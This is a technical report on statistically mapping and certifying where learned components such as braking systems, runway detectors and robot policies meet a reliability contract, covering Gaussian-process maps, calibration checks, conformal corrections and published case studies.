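If wrongly accepting a condition costs as much as wrongly refusing it, the confidence cut-off is 50%, which is the mean-prediction rule. The cut-off rises to 95% if wrong acceptance costs 19 times as much, and to 99% if it costs 99 times as much. For example, if wrongly refusing an hour of driving loses €50 of service and wrongly accepting one causes €4,950 of expected harm, the tester should require 99% confidence at each condition.

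The ratio is hard to estimate, but it has little effect on the noise limit. Raising the ratio from 99 to 999 lowers the limit at 20 m/s only from 2.15 to 2.04. If both losses are proportional to how often a condition occurs, frequency cancels out, and common and rare conditions require the same confidence. Crash severity doesn't cancel out, so the required confidence should rise with speed.

This calculation, which follows a result by Zanette and colleagues, assumes that losses add up over conditions and that every bad condition causes the same loss. A condition with a satisfaction probability of 0.989 therefore counts as heavily as one with 0.002. The pointwise rule minimises the expected loss if each bad condition does separate harm, but the tester needs joint confidence if one bad condition would invalidate a certificate for the whole region.

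### Bayesian confidence and frequentist guarantees

All the confidence levels so far are Bayesian. A 95% level means that the region is acceptable with probability 95%, given the test results, the kernel and the noise model. This probability averages over the functions that are plausible under the model. A frequentist guarantee concerns the one function that describes the real component. At the 95% level, if the tester repeated the whole campaign many times, the procedure would accept a bad region in at most 5% of the repetitions.

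In *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization*, Fiedler, Menn and colleagues (2024) generated 100 functions, produced 10,000 noisy data sets from each, and checked whether the band μ ± 2σ contained the whole function. The band failed in an average of 2,727 of the 10,000 data sets per function, with a standard deviation of 3,882 across functions. This spread means the band was reliable for some functions and failed most of the time for others. These failures occurred even though the kernel had the correct length scale, but the data covered only a quarter of the range checked.

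Fiedler and colleagues also ran SafeOpt, which is meant to search for the best setting without testing an unsafe one. With a multiplier of 2, it tested an unsafe setting in 2,862 of 10,000 runs on one function.

Rigorous frequentist bounds exist. A version of the bound in Fiedler, Scherer and Trimpe (2021), in *Practical and Rigorous Uncertainty Bounds for Gaussian Process Regression*, replaces the fixed multiplier b with

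β = B + (R/√λ) · √(ln det(I + K/λ) − 2 ln δ),

where R limits the size of the noise, λ is the noise variance used in the fit (at most 1 here), K is the kernel matrix of the tested conditions and δ is now the allowed probability of error. The bound holds for all conditions and all numbers of tests at once. A tester can therefore look at the results after every run and stop at any time, which would invalidate an ordinary 95% confidence interval.

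The difficulty is that the tester must know B, an upper limit on the function's norm, before the tests have revealed the function. The norm measures how large and how variable the function is relative to the kernel. For the braking car, the latent value reaches 13.3 at 10 m/s and noise 0, so with a kernel amplitude of 1 and a prior mean of 0, B must be at least 13.3. At a standard deviation of 0.3, B alone would lower the noise limit at 20 m/s from 2.5 to 0.5. A larger amplitude reduces the required B, but the tester still has to know a limit in advance.

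*Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control* (2025) concludes that algorithms relying on a limit on the true function's norm cannot currently be guaranteed safe in practice. *Safe exploration in reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces* (2025) instead estimates the norm from data, but assumes that it comes from the same distribution as the norms of randomly generated functions. The 2024 study by Fiedler and colleagues replaces the norm with a limit on the function's steepness. An engineer may be able to justify a steepness limit from physics for braking distance, but hardly for a neural network's response to the angle of the sun.

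Bayesian intervals sometimes have good frequentist coverage. *Frequentist coverage and sup-norm convergence rate in Gaussian process regression* (2017) shows that, with enough data, 95% intervals contain the true value slightly more than 95% of the time, as long as the prior doesn't assume too much smoothness. In two examples with one axis, coverage was 97.6% and 96.9%.

The very smooth kernel used in the braking example is riskier. *Can we trust Bayesian uncertainty quantification from Gaussian process priors* (2019) proves that, when the software tunes this kernel to the data, the resulting uncertainty range is unreliable for some functions, even after some widening. Widening the range by a factor that grows with the logarithm of the number of observations makes it reliable for a large class of functions, but not for all. A tester who reports 95% confidence should therefore also state the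 kernel and noise model, and check the accepted region with new runs not used in the fit.

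## How a map goes wrong and how to check it

Comparing a map with new runs exposes some of its errors. Others stay hidden until the component is in use, because the new runs share the flaw that caused them.

### A length scale that is too long

If the length scale is too long, the map makes confident predictions across untested gaps. Suppose tests have established a latent value of 3 at both 15 and 25 m/s, with no tests in between. With a prior mean of 0 and an amplitude of 1, the prediction at 20 m/s depends heavily on the length scale.

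| Length scale | Predicted latent value | Standard deviation | Probability of meeting 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 m/s | 2.17 | 0.86 | 43% |
| 10 m/s | 3.42 | 0.34 | 99.9% |

Kernel settings with the highest likelihood can still give poorly calibrated uncertainty. In *Design-marginal calibration of Gaussian process predictive distributions*, Pion and Vazquez (2025) fitted a Gaussian process to 150 exact values of a standard test function and checked it at 1,500 new points. With the highest-likelihood settings, it predicted the function accurately, but the share of true values inside its prediction intervals did not match the stated level.

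To detect the problem, the tester can run new tests in the widest gaps and divide each prediction error by its predicted standard deviation, which should include the run-to-run noise. These ratios should have a standard deviation of about 1. If it is 2, the intervals are only half as wide as they should be. The tester should check steep parts of the map separately, because a length scale that suits most of the map can be too long for them, as in the epidemic experiment.

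Another quick check is to halve the length scale, refit the map and see which conditions drop out of the accepted region. Their acceptance depends most on the kernel, so they most need further runs.

### Pockets that no test has hit

The map does not show a small region of failures that lies between the tested conditions. The tester can only work out how large a region could have gone undetected.

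On a square grid of n tests with two axes, the largest round gap between tests covers π/(2n) of the map, or 0.39% for 400 tests. On the braking map, where speed runs from 10 to 30 m/s and noise from 0 to 4, that 0.39% gap is 1.4 m/s wide and 0.28 noise units high. With more axes, the gaps become much wider. A grid with five levels on each of four axes takes 625 tests and can still miss a pocket 40% as wide as the map.

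Randomly placed tests do somewhat worse. A pocket has to cover at least 0.75% of the map for 400 random tests to have a 95% chance of hitting it. A test that hits the pocket can still pass. If the component fails one run in ten there, the pocket has to cover at least 7.5% of the map for the 400 tests to have a 95% chance of producing even one failure.

Sampling rules that concentrate tests near the boundary leave fewer for everywhere else. If 300 of the 400 tests go to the boundary and the other 100 are spread at random over the interior, a pocket must cover 3% of the interior to have the same chance of a hit. *Efficient regime boundary detection in discontinuous simulation models* acknowledges this weakness in its own sampling method, which refines a piece of boundary that the first batch found but has no obvious way to find a separate piece.

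The tester should keep some evenly spread tests throughout the campaign and add targeted ones where engineers expect trouble, such as low sun or tunnel exits. If a test fails deep inside the accepted region, the tester should repeat that condition and test nearby ones. Where the map predicts a 0.9999 probability of meeting the contract, a hundred runs would produce a failure only about 1% of the time, so even one failure is reason to doubt the map there.

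### Abrupt changes

A smooth model turns a jump into a slope, which makes the map too optimistic on one side and too pessimistic on the other. The software may also shorten the length scale everywhere to fit the jump, which adds needless uncertainty to the rest of the map. If a safety margin drops straight from 20 metres to −5, it never equals the threshold under any condition.

The regime-boundary study compared two ways of handling such jumps. The regression approach fitted a Gaussian process to the simulator's output and chose tests with the straddle or variance rule. The classification approach recorded only which side of the threshold each result fell on and fitted a support vector machine, which separates two groups with the widest possible gap. The study's new sampling method generates candidate tests by moving along the estimated boundary, then selects a well-spread batch.

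In the first simulation, a ball rolls over a hilly track and stops in one of two hollows. Regression did well with few tests but then fell behind, and with the straddle rule it never reached an F-score of 0.97 within 250 tests. The second simulation was a genetic switch with four parameters and two stable states. Regression did not reach 0.95 in any repetition, while the new classification method sometimes reached 0.99. Regression also did poorly in a simulated dam break, where the output changed steeply.

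According to the study, regression would be more efficient than classification on its smooth test functions. All its simulators were also deterministic, so one run was enough to label a condition. For a component that fails at random and a threshold of 0.99, labelling one condition takes hundreds of runs. A classifier is then more useful for finding where behaviour changes than for replacing the map. If the tester already knows where the jump is, such as the brightness at which the headlights come on, the simplest remedy is to fit a separate map on each side.

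An overall accuracy score can miss a local error. In the same study, some methods with similar F-scores produced very different boundaries. The study also measured the Hausdorff distance, the farthest that any point on either boundary, true or estimated, lies from the other boundary. On winding boundaries, rules that tested only the points closest to the estimated boundary missed whole stretches of the true one and did worse than random tests by this measure.

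### A variable left off the map

A map averages over everything that varies within the runs, so it goes out of date when that variation changes. In the speed-only map described earlier, 0.5% of runs had a noise level of 3, and the limit was 23.4 m/s. If a wet winter raises that share to 5%, the satisfaction probability at the limit falls from 0.99 to about 0.95, so the car fails about five times as often at a speed the map still shows as acceptable.

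This error will show up in results from actual use but not in more runs of the same simulator, which still uses the old share of noisy runs. Among 100 recorded braking events at that speed, the map predicts one failure, but the new conditions produce about five. If the map were still right, the chance of five or more failures would be only 0.3%.

To find the cause, the tester can plot failures against every logged quantity that is not an axis. The remedy is to make the responsible quantity an axis, which may not require new tests if the original runs recorded it.

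### Conditions that the tester could not set exactly

On a test track, a driver who aims for 20 m/s may reach 19 or 21. At that speed, each extra metre per second adds 3.8 metres to the distance the car needs. If the speed varies with a standard deviation of 1 m/s, the measured pass rate at noise 3 drops from 0.91 to about 0.85, although the car is the same.

A steady error is more dangerous. If the instrument on the track reads 1 m/s too high, the limit at noise 3 comes out as 19.7 m/s instead of 18.7. At a true 19.7 m/s the car fails on about 6% of runs, six times as often as the contract allows. The first remedy is to measure the conditions independently in every run and fit the map to the measured values rather than the intended ones.

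The tester also has to choose tests without knowing exactly where they will land. Inatsu, Karasuyama and colleagues (2019), in *Active learning for level set estimation under cost-dependent input uncertainty*, developed a rule for this problem when several kinds of equipment are available and the more precise ones cost more. On a track, the options might be a human driver and a driving robot. The score for aiming at condition x with equipment that costs c is

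(1/c) · [expected number of classified conditions after the test − number classified now],

where the expectation covers both the result and the place where the test might land. The rule therefore uses imprecise equipment where a near miss is almost as informative as a hit, and pays for precision elsewhere.

If the model is correct, then with probability 1 − δ, any condition that the final map puts on the wrong side of the threshold is within a chosen tolerance of it. For N conditions, this requires intervals of μ ± bσ with b² = 2 ln(N/δ), so b is 4.2 for 400 conditions and 95% confidence. Testing is certain to end if each condition has a setting that can land near it and the tester makes enough of the choices at random, but the proof gives no estimate of how long this takes.

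In simulated tests with three levels of precision, averaging over the possible landing points improved accuracy, and mixing the three levels worked better than using only one. In a study of 400 protein variants, estimating the landing distribution during testing worked almost as well as knowing it in advance. Inatsu and colleagues left out the random choices in these experiments, so the proof that testing ends does not cover the version they tried.

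### A simulator that differs from reality

The braking map assumes a deceleration of 6 m/s². If the real car decelerates at only 5.5 m/s², then at 20 m/s and noise 2.5, on the edge of the accepted region, the mean margin is 8.6 metres instead of 11.7, and the satisfaction probability is 0.96 instead of 0.99.

Physical tests can detect this kind of difference with few runs if they record margins. If simulation has already established the expected margin, about 11 physical runs at that condition would put the 3-metre shift two standard errors from zero, compared with about 150 if the tests recorded only pass or fail.

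One way to combine simulated and physical tests is to model the real margin as the simulated margin plus a correction, and to fit a second Gaussian process to the correction. This works well when the correction is simpler than the margin. In this example, the correction is −v²/132 metres regardless of the noise, which is −1.7 metres at 15 m/s and −4.7 metres at 25 m/s. Physical runs at a few speeds would therefore be enough to estimate it.

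The tester can also treat simulation and reality as two related categories in a joint model. If their latent values have a correlation of 0.9, even perfect knowledge of the simulator removes only 81% of the variance for the real component. Simulation alone can therefore reduce a standard deviation of 1 to 0.44 at best. Reaching 0.3 at an isolated condition then takes about six physical margin runs, compared with ten without simulation. Overestimating the correlation makes the map overconfident, and the tester can estimate it only by running physical tests.

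Physical failures can damage equipment or injure people. *Failure-adverse closed-loop statistical verification* (2019) therefore divides testing into a simulation stage and a hardware stage, and chooses hardware tests that are informative but unlikely to fail. In two case studies, this greatly reduced the number of failures without making the predictions less accurate. The approach suits tests that measure the margin by which a component passes or fails, because even a comfortable pass shows whether the simulator predicted that margin correctly.

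### Why the tests that built the map cannot check it

The raw pass rate among actively chosen tests is a poor estimate of overall performance. The operating distribution at the start has six combinations of speed and noise and a true average pass rate of 0.985. If a sampling rule places 40% of 400 tests at 20 m/s and noise 3, another 40% at 25 m/s and noise 1, and 5% at each of the other four combinations, the expected pass rate is only 0.86. It is lower because most of the tests are at conditions where the car is more likely to fail.

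Importance sampling can correct this by weighting each test result by its condition's share of use divided by that condition's share of the tests. The weight is 10 at 15 m/s and noise 1, and 0.175 at 20 m/s and noise 3. The weighted average is again 0.985 in expectation, and its standard error is 0.0017, compared with 0.0061 for 400 tests drawn in proportion to use.

That precision depends on the car being as safe as expected where it had few tests. If the true satisfaction probability at 15 m/s and noise 1 were 0.99 instead of almost 1, the standard error would rise to about 0.011. The tester would probably not notice, since there would still be an 82% chance that all 20 runs there pass.

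When the rule picks from a fixed pool and never repeats a condition, the weights have to allow for the shrinking pool. Farquhar, Gal and Rainforth (2021), in *On Statistical Bias In Active Learning*, derived a weight for the m-th of M tests from a pool of N conditions:

1 + (N − M)/(N − m) · (1/((N − m + 1)q) − 1),

where q is the probability with which the rule chose that condition. The weighted average is unbiased if every remaining condition had some chance of selection at every step. The straddle rule always takes the highest score, so it doesn't qualify. Farquhar and colleagues suggest picking a condition at random a small fraction of the time.

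Even with correct weights, the tester cannot check a map against the data used to fit it. The proof assumes that the predictions were fixed independently of the tests, but a fitted map has adapted to chance features of those tests. With noise-free data, for example, a Gaussian process passes exactly through every result, so its error at the tested points is zero. Pion and Vazquez recommend an independent set of test points because leaving out one result at a time avoids this zero error but still introduces bias.

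### What 299 fresh passes support

Suppose the tester fixes the accepted region, then draws 299 conditions from it at random and runs the component once at each. All 299 runs pass. Each run's chance of passing was the average satisfaction probability over the region, so the earlier calculation for a single condition applies to that average. The tester can say with 95% confidence that this average is at least 0.99, even if the Gaussian process was badly wrong.

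The satisfaction probability can still be below 0.99 at some conditions. If the component always fails in 0.5% of the region and never fails elsewhere, the average is 0.995 and there is a 22% chance that all 299 runs pass. If it always fails in only 0.1% of the region, that chance is 74%.

The average also depends on how the conditions were drawn. Drawing them evenly over the region gives every part equal weight, while drawing them in proportion to use makes the average more informative about how many failures to expect and less informative about rare conditions.

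Dividing the region into parts gives more detail but takes more runs. To support an average pass rate of at least 0.99 in each of ten parts, with 95% confidence in all ten statements together, the tester needs 528 straight passes in each part, or 5,280 runs in total. Each statement still describes only the average over its part.

If a tester cuts the area around a failed run out of the region, the remaining passes can't be counted as a fair sample of the smaller region, because the results helped decide its boundary. The smaller region needs a new set of runs.

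### Calibration plots and the Brier score

The tester can also use fresh runs to check the map's individual probabilities. To make a calibration plot, the tester groups the runs by predicted satisfaction probability and compares each group's average prediction with its pass rate. On a well-calibrated map, about 90% of the runs with predictions near 0.9 pass. The runs have to extend beyond the accepted region to include such predictions.

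The plot is weakest at high thresholds. In a group of 100 runs with a predicted probability of 0.99, three or fewer failures would look normal. If the true probability were 0.97, the group would still have three or fewer failures 65% of the time.

Margins allow a more sensitive check. For each fresh run, the tester calculates the model's predicted probability of a margin at or below the observed one. If the model is calibrated, these values are spread evenly between 0 and 1. Pion and Vazquez explain that, in a histogram of these values, peaks at both ends mean the predicted intervals are too narrow, and a hump in the middle means they are too wide. Separate histograms for different parts of the map are useful because errors in opposite directions can cancel out in a combined one.

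A map can be well calibrated without being useful. For the braking car, a map that predicts 0.985 for every run is perfectly calibrated on average, but it doesn't show where the car fails. The Brier score depends on both calibration and how well the predictions separate good conditions from bad ones. For individual runs, it is the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the result (1 for a pass, 0 for a failure), so lower scores are better. Under the original operating distribution, the constant map has an expected score of 0.0147 and the true map 0.0088. Even the true map scores above zero because it can't predict the outcome of each run.

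Near a strict threshold, the Brier score barely penalizes dangerous errors. If the true probability is 0.99 and the map predicts 0.999, the map understates the failure rate tenfold, but the expected score rises by less than 1%. The logarithmic score, the average of −ln(probability given to the actual result), rises by 25%, so it is better for comparing maps in this range.

### Conformal corrections

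Conformal methods use the errors on held-out runs to set the width of prediction intervals, so they do not need normal noise or a correct kernel. Fan, Qin and colleagues (2020), in *Statistical Verification of Autonomous Systems using Surrogate Models and Conformal Inference*, applied one to safety margins. A one-sided version for an accepted region works as follows:

1. Fit the map to the actively chosen tests.
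2. Make n fresh runs at conditions drawn at random from the region.
3. For each run, calculate the shortfall, which is the predicted margin minus the observed one.
4. Sort the shortfalls from smallest to largest and take number k = (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up. Call it d.

A new run drawn the same way then has a margin of at least its predicted value minus d, with probability at least 1 − α. If every predicted margin in the region exceeds d, the average satisfaction probability is at least 1 − α.

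The late detections described earlier, which affect 2% of runs, show the advantage. At 15 m/s and noise 3, the normal model predicted a satisfaction probability of 0.9998. About six of 299 fresh runs would have late detections, so d at the 99% level would be about 30 metres, more than the predicted margin of 23 metres. The tester therefore could not claim a satisfaction probability of 0.99, and this is the right result because the true probability is 0.982.

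The guarantee averages over the conditions in the region, so the interval could fail far more often in one corner. It also averages over the possible sets of held-out runs. With 99 runs at the 99% level, d is the largest shortfall, and 37% of such sets give an interval that holds less than 99% of the time. With 299 runs and d still set to the largest shortfall, this share drops to 5%, by the same calculation as for 299 straight passes.

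Fan and colleagues used the method to divide a parameter space into safe, unsafe and undecided parts, drawing new random samples each time they split a part. For an underpowered car that must climb a hill, they ran 100 simulations in each of 364 parts and classified 89% of the space as safe and the rest as unsafe. In an aircraft ground-collision test, they classified only 4% as safe. Their study of blood-glucose control used ten simulations per part, which is too few for its stated level of 95%, because even with all ten held out, the rule would require the eleventh smallest error and there would be only ten.

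Conformal methods usually assume that the held-out runs and the new run are exchangeable, meaning that every ordering of their results is equally likely. Active sampling breaks this assumption because each result influences the choice of the next test. *Conformal Prediction Under Feedback Covariate Shift for Biomolecular Design* (2022) formalised the problem for one round of choices.

*Conformal Validity Guarantees Exist for Any Data Distribution* (Prinster, Stanton and colleagues, 2024) extended the theory to many rounds. Its method weights each held-out error by the probability, under the selection rule, that this result would come last. The exact weights quickly require too much computation, so the method uses only the last few rounds. Over 70 rounds of testing with a Gaussian process, standard conformal intervals contained the result less often than the target rate, while the weighted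 intervals met it. In a protein-design experiment, however, some weighted intervals were infinitely wide.

The weighted method requires the selection probabilities and assumes that the same conditions always produce the same distribution of results, which a shift in an omitted variable would violate. The experiments also concern the next chosen test, whereas a safety tester wants to know about runs in use. The simpler solution is to choose tests actively for fitting the map and use only fresh random runs for the conformal step. The guarantee then holds however the tester chose the earlier tests.

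Choosing the region after seeing the check also undermines the guarantee. Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues (2026), in *Conformal Policy Control*, note that picking the boldest option that still looks safe favours options whose risk is underestimated. If a tester tries 20 regions, all with an average pass rate just below 0.99, and checks each with its own 299 runs, the chance that at least one region passes is about 64%.

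The method starts from an option known to be safe and moves to bolder ones only while the estimated risk stays within the limit. A tester can do something similar by fixing a sequence of growing regions in advance, checking each with fresh runs, and stopping at the first failed check. The tester can accept a bad region only if the first bad one in the sequence passes its check, which happens at most 5% of the time, however long the sequence is.

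## Maps of learned components in published studies

Published studies of learned components mostly map something other than a satisfaction probability. Some predict whether a single run will fail, while others predict a safety margin or a score for partial success. (Quindlen and colleagues did map satisfaction probabilities, but their controllers were not neural networks.)

### A neural network that detects runways

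In 2023, Moss and colleagues tested a prototype network meant to help an autonomous aircraft land. The network takes an image from a forward-facing camera and predicts the corners of the runway and a box around the runway. The test images came from the flight simulator X-Plane. The map's two axes were the glide slope angle, from 1 to 7 degrees, and the distance to the runway, from 0.1 to 4 nautical miles.

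Bayesian safety validation fits a Gaussian process to pass/fail results on a latent scale. It first replaces each 0 with a number slightly above 0 and each 1 with a number slightly below 1, which keeps the latent values finite. In each round, three sampling rules each choose one test. Let f be the predicted probability of failure at condition x, σ its uncertainty, p how often x occurs in use, t the round number and α a constant.

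- The uncertainty rule picks the condition with the highest σ · p^(1/(αt)).
- The boundary rule picks the highest (f(1 − f) + 0.1σ) · p^(1/(αt)). The product f(1 − f) is largest where f is 0.5.
- The failure rule draws a condition at random, in proportion to use, from those where f + 0.1σ is at least 0.5.

The exponent shrinks over the rounds, so the first two rules favour common conditions at first and eventually treat common and rare ones alike. The failure rule favours common conditions throughout.

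After the last round, the software turns the map into one failure probability. It lays a grid of 500 by 500 points over the map and calculates

P(failure) = Σ p(x) g(x) / Σ p(x),

where g(x) is 1 if the predicted probability of failure is at least 0.5 and 0 otherwise. This step needs no further runs of the detector, so the 250,000 points take little time.

Moss and colleagues assumed an operating distribution in which glide slopes had a mean of 3 degrees and a standard deviation of 0.5 degrees, and short distances had more weight than long ones. After 999 tests, 571 of which failed, they estimated a failure probability of 0.58%. The same number of tests drawn at random from this distribution would have produced about six failures, and an estimate with a standard error of about 41% of its value.

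Like the braking car's average, this estimate depends on the assumed distribution. Suppose a detector fails at every glide slope above 4.25 degrees and nowhere else. It fails on 0.6% of approaches if the glide slope has a standard deviation of 0.5 degrees, and on 1.9% if the standard deviation is 0.6 degrees, although the map is the same. Moss and colleagues recommend learning the distribution from flight data.

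The runway estimate settled after just over 400 tests, but nobody knows the detector's true failure probability. The estimate would have looked just as steady if all the tests had missed some region of failures. Moss and colleagues suggest flying some of the conditions that are safe to fly and comparing the results with the simulator's. The method was already supplementing the US Federal Aviation Administration's certification process for an autonomous cargo aircraft.

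### How the runway method did on known functions

Moss and colleagues measured the accuracy of Bayesian safety validation on three artificial functions with two axes and known failure probabilities. They gave two competing methods 252,500 tests per repetition: plain Monte Carlo, which draws conditions in proportion to use, and population Monte Carlo, which gradually moves its draws towards the failures it finds. Bayesian safety validation reached a smaller error than both and settled within 1,000 tests on every function, and after roughly 100 on two of them.

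Neither Monte Carlo method fits a map, so this comparison mixes the benefit of the map with the benefit of the sampling rules. A second comparison separates the two by fitting the same Gaussian process to 999 tests chosen in different ways. The table gives the error in the estimated failure probability as a percentage of the true value.

| Choice of tests | One failure region | Two square regions | Three smooth regions |
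|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 26% | 17% | 4.9% |
| Latin hypercube | 45% | 24% | 10% |
| Sobol sequence | 51% | 27% | 0.8% |
| Grid | 58% | 26% | 0.3% |
| The three rules | 0.7% | 0.7% | 0.1% |

The four simpler designs classified 98.6% to 99.4% of each map correctly, yet some of their failure estimates were off by half. This is probably because the estimate depends mostly on a short stretch of the pass/fail boundary near the common conditions, where the evenly spread designs had few tests. On the third function, a plain grid did almost as well as the three rules, so the gain from using the rules varies a lot from problem to problem.

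An ablation study, which removes parts of a method to see what each contributes, used the function with two square failure regions and only 90 tests. The boundary rule alone had an error of 94%. Without a rule that explores, the search can keep refining the first failure region it finds and miss the other. The uncertainty rule alone had an error of 4.4%, and all three rules together had 3.6%, a small difference for five repetitions. The uncertainty and boundary rules together classified 98.0% of the map correctly, and adding the failure rule did not improve this (97.8%).

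### Why the runway map is not a map for a 0.99 threshold

Moss and colleagues treat the runway detector as deterministic, so each combination of angle and distance either passes or fails, and 0.5 is a natural threshold between predicting a pass and predicting a failure.

A component that fails at random needs a different boundary on the map. If the braking car's contract requires it to stop in time with probability 0.99, the car breaks the contract well before that probability falls to one half. The published formulas also leave out run-to-run noise, so the fitted map matches every test result exactly, and one lucky pass would make a condition look safe. The runway detector would also fail at random if weather and time of day varied within the runs instead of staying fixed.

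They did try the method on a simulated agent with random outcomes, which failed on about 0.041% of ordinary runs. The sampling rules raised the share of failures to about 9%. They calculated the failure probability from the weighted test results instead of the fitted map. This gives an average with a confidence interval, but not a satisfaction probability for each starting condition. The 2026 method by Dietrich and colleagues, described earlier, adds a guaranteed upper bound to an average of this kind.

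### Boundaries described by simple shapes

A different line of work, mostly from NASA's Ames Research Center, describes the boundary as a geometric shape. *Bayesian Statistics and Uncertainty Quantification for Safety Boundary Analysis in Complex Systems* describes an early version that proposes candidate shapes and estimates their parameters from a few simulation runs. *A framework for the analysis of adaptive systems using bayesian statistics* (2020) applies the approach to NASA's adaptive flight control system, and *A Framework for the Analysis of Deep Neural Networks* (He and Schumann, 2020) applies it to neural networks.

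An ellipse on a map with two axes needs only a centre, two widths and an angle. An engineer can understand it at a glance, and an onboard computer can quickly check whether a condition lies inside it. But the true boundary may not resemble any shape on the list. An ellipse that fits the boundary well on average will cross it in places and include some unsafe conditions, so a safety limit should use an ellipse that lies entirely inside the boundary.

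The SYSAI software replaces the single Gaussian process with a collection of regression trees. Each tree divides the map into parts and fits a simple model to each, and the differences between the trees indicate the uncertainty. The sampling rule favours conditions near the predicted boundary.

### A network that steers an aircraft along the runway

The main application of SYSAI to a neural network is a system that keeps a taxiing aircraft on the runway's centreline. The network uses images from a wing-mounted camera to estimate how far the aircraft is from the centreline and which way it is heading, and a simple controller then steers. Each run takes about three minutes because X-Plane simulates in real time. At that rate, the grid from the beginning of the report, with 299 runs at each of 400 points, would take 249 days.

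*Toward Runtime Assurance of Complex Systems with AI Components* (He, Schumann and Yu, 2022) varied an aircraft's starting position and heading. A run passed if the aircraft never strayed more than a set distance from the centreline. Almost no runs passed with a limit of 30 feet, about half passed with 40 feet, and all passed with 50 feet. The choice of limit therefore mattered more than the starting position or heading. At 40 feet, runs that started to the left of the centreline did much better than runs that started to the right. A gap in the training data, the placement of the camera or a fault in the controller could explain this difference.

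The fitted surface in this study gives the largest expected distance from the centreline, and the boundary is the line where that distance equals 40 feet. The surface maps a safety margin, but it doesn't include the run-to-run variation needed to turn it into a satisfaction map.

In *Statistical learning framework for safety and failure analysis*, He, Yu and colleagues studied camera faults in the same system. They first varied the brightness and contrast of the image. The boundary between safe and unsafe combinations was curved, so separate limits on brightness and contrast would either exclude some safe combinations or include some unsafe ones. Most of the failed runs ended with the aircraft veering left onto the grass, but in one the engine had run out of fuel and the aircraft never moved. That failure gives no information about the network's response to light, which is a good reason to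 look at individual failures before fitting a map to them.

For another map, they placed a black square on the image to imitate dirt or an insect on the lens and used its coordinates as the two axes. The square had little effect in most positions, but near the horizon or close to the front wheel, even a small one caused large errors. A 2024 extension of this work, He and Schumann's *Statistical Analysis and Runtime Monitoring for an AI-based Autonomous Centerline Tracking System*, compared two networks. The first did better overall, so a single average would favour it everywhere, but it had some critical dirt positions. The second was less sensitive to where the dirt was.

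The clearest result maps success against a single variable, the time of day. The designers had trained the network on images from 9 a.m. Success was lower earlier in the morning, when the images were darker, and collapsed in the afternoon, when the aircraft cast a shadow on the runway. He and colleagues place the drop after 1 p.m., while He and Schumann place it after 2 p.m. The 2024 paper derives an operating rule from the analysis that allows the system to run until 2:30 p.m., which is past the drop in both accounts.

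The hour is also a poor axis for a general limit, since it is only a proxy for brightness and the position of the shadow. At the same hour, both would change with the season, cloud cover and runway direction.

The maps in the 2024 paper exposed weaknesses that the designers could act on. The paper does not report the total number of runs or compare the boundary-seeking rule with random or evenly spread tests, so it does not show how many runs the rule saved.

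### Driving functions

Researchers have used similar tools for automated driving, often with a different goal. *Bayesian Optimization applied for accelerated Virtual Validation of the Autonomous Driving Function* (2025) fits a Gaussian process to a measure of how critical each simulated scenario is. The measure can be the time to collision or the post-encroachment time, which is the time between one road user leaving a point and another reaching it.

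Bayesian optimisation uses such a model to look for extreme values, in this case the most critical scenarios. Like any worst-case search, it does little to locate the boundary. But a criticality measure is a kind of safety margin, so a tester could reuse the same runs to fit a map and then add new runs near the boundary.

*Active Learning Optimization for Boundary Identification Using Machine Learning-Assisted Method* (2022) combines active learning with a support vector machine to find the boundary where a driving algorithm stops working. The aim is to save computation, since each simulation has to render images, calculate the physics and control the other road users. Like the runway map, the result separates conditions that pass from those that fail.

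### A robot policy mapped with 2,331 real trials

The most thorough recent map is of π0, a neural network that turns camera images and a written instruction into robot arm movements. In *Active Real-World Factor-Based Evaluation for Generalist Robot Policies*, Liao, Cui and colleagues (2026) tested π0 after training it further on three tasks: lifting a block, setting a cup upright, and taking the lid off a pot before putting a block inside.

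Liao and colleagues varied the object's position on an 11 by 11 grid, and used three table heights and three positions of the camera that views the scene. They ran every valid combination once on the real robot, for a total of 2,331 trials of about a minute each, or about 39 hours. Few studies have such a complete set of physical tests to use as a reference.

Performance depended most on the position of the object, somewhat less on the position of the camera and least on the height of the table. This ranking applies only to changes of the sizes tested. Objects were moved about 6 inches from a familiar part of the table to an unfamiliar one, the new camera position was about 2.5 feet from the old ones, and the table height changed by one inch. When two conditions changed together, the loss in performance was roughly the sum of the separate losses.

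The map also showed that the arm did much worse at the lowest table height than at the highest, although it was trained on equal numbers of demonstrations at both.

Each trial returned a score for progress. In the block task, for example, touching the block earned 1.5 points and grasping it earned 2. The average score does not determine the satisfaction probability. An arm would average 1.5 if it always touched the block but never grasped it, or if it grasped the block in three trials out of four and scored zero in the other.

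Each combination had only one trial, so the experiment also cannot show how often a second attempt would give a different result. Liao and colleagues assumed that this variation was negligible because they saw consistent behaviour when they repeated some conditions. That assumption may be good enough for deciding where to collect more training data, but not for a threshold of 0.99, because an arm that fails one time in twenty would look consistent over a handful of repeats.

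### Light and camera position

Two other studies from 2026 suggest that robot policies can perform well despite changes in light. *RoboLab* (2026), a simulation benchmark, varied the shadows, the colour of the light and, by a factor of 500, its intensity. The success rate stayed between 90% and 100%. Camera position mattered much more. Successful runs often required the robot's wrist camera to stay close to its usual position, while the external camera could move further.

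*Camera equalisation of an 11.5x drop in environmental illuminance* (2026) tested four policies on a real robot arm at average light levels of 519 and 45 lux. No policy gained or lost more than one success in ten. The camera evened out much of the change before the images reached the network, so the brightness of the recorded image may be a better axis for mapping such a system than room light.

The experiment also shows that a small grid gives imprecise results for a single policy. It had 80 runs, ten for each policy at each light level, and the uncertainty in the change for one policy was about ±40 percentage points. Combining the four policies showed that an average drop of 20 points or more was unlikely, with a probability of 2.4%. With success rates near one half, a tester would need about 200 runs at each light level for a 10-point change in one policy to equal two standard errors.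 Even ten passes out of ten show only that the satisfaction probability is at least 0.74, with 95% confidence.

These results are consistent with the centreline network's failure in the afternoon, because "lighting" covers several conditions and a component can tolerate one but fail under another. The network's designers had trained it on images from one time of day, and it failed because of a shadow across the markings it had to follow.

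### What active selection saved on real robots

Liao and colleagues had results for every combination, so they could replay many test campaigns without running the robot again. Each replayed campaign had 100 trials, and the active ones began with 30 random trials. Liao and colleagues tried several statistical models and sampling rules, all designed to improve the map as a whole.

The active campaigns typically needed 20 to 40 fewer trials to match the best accuracy that random testing reached. On a measure that also included the quality of the map's uncertainty estimates, they needed 50 to 65 fewer. Their results also varied less from one campaign to the next, which matters to a tester who can run only one. Random testing still performed well, and not every active combination beat it.

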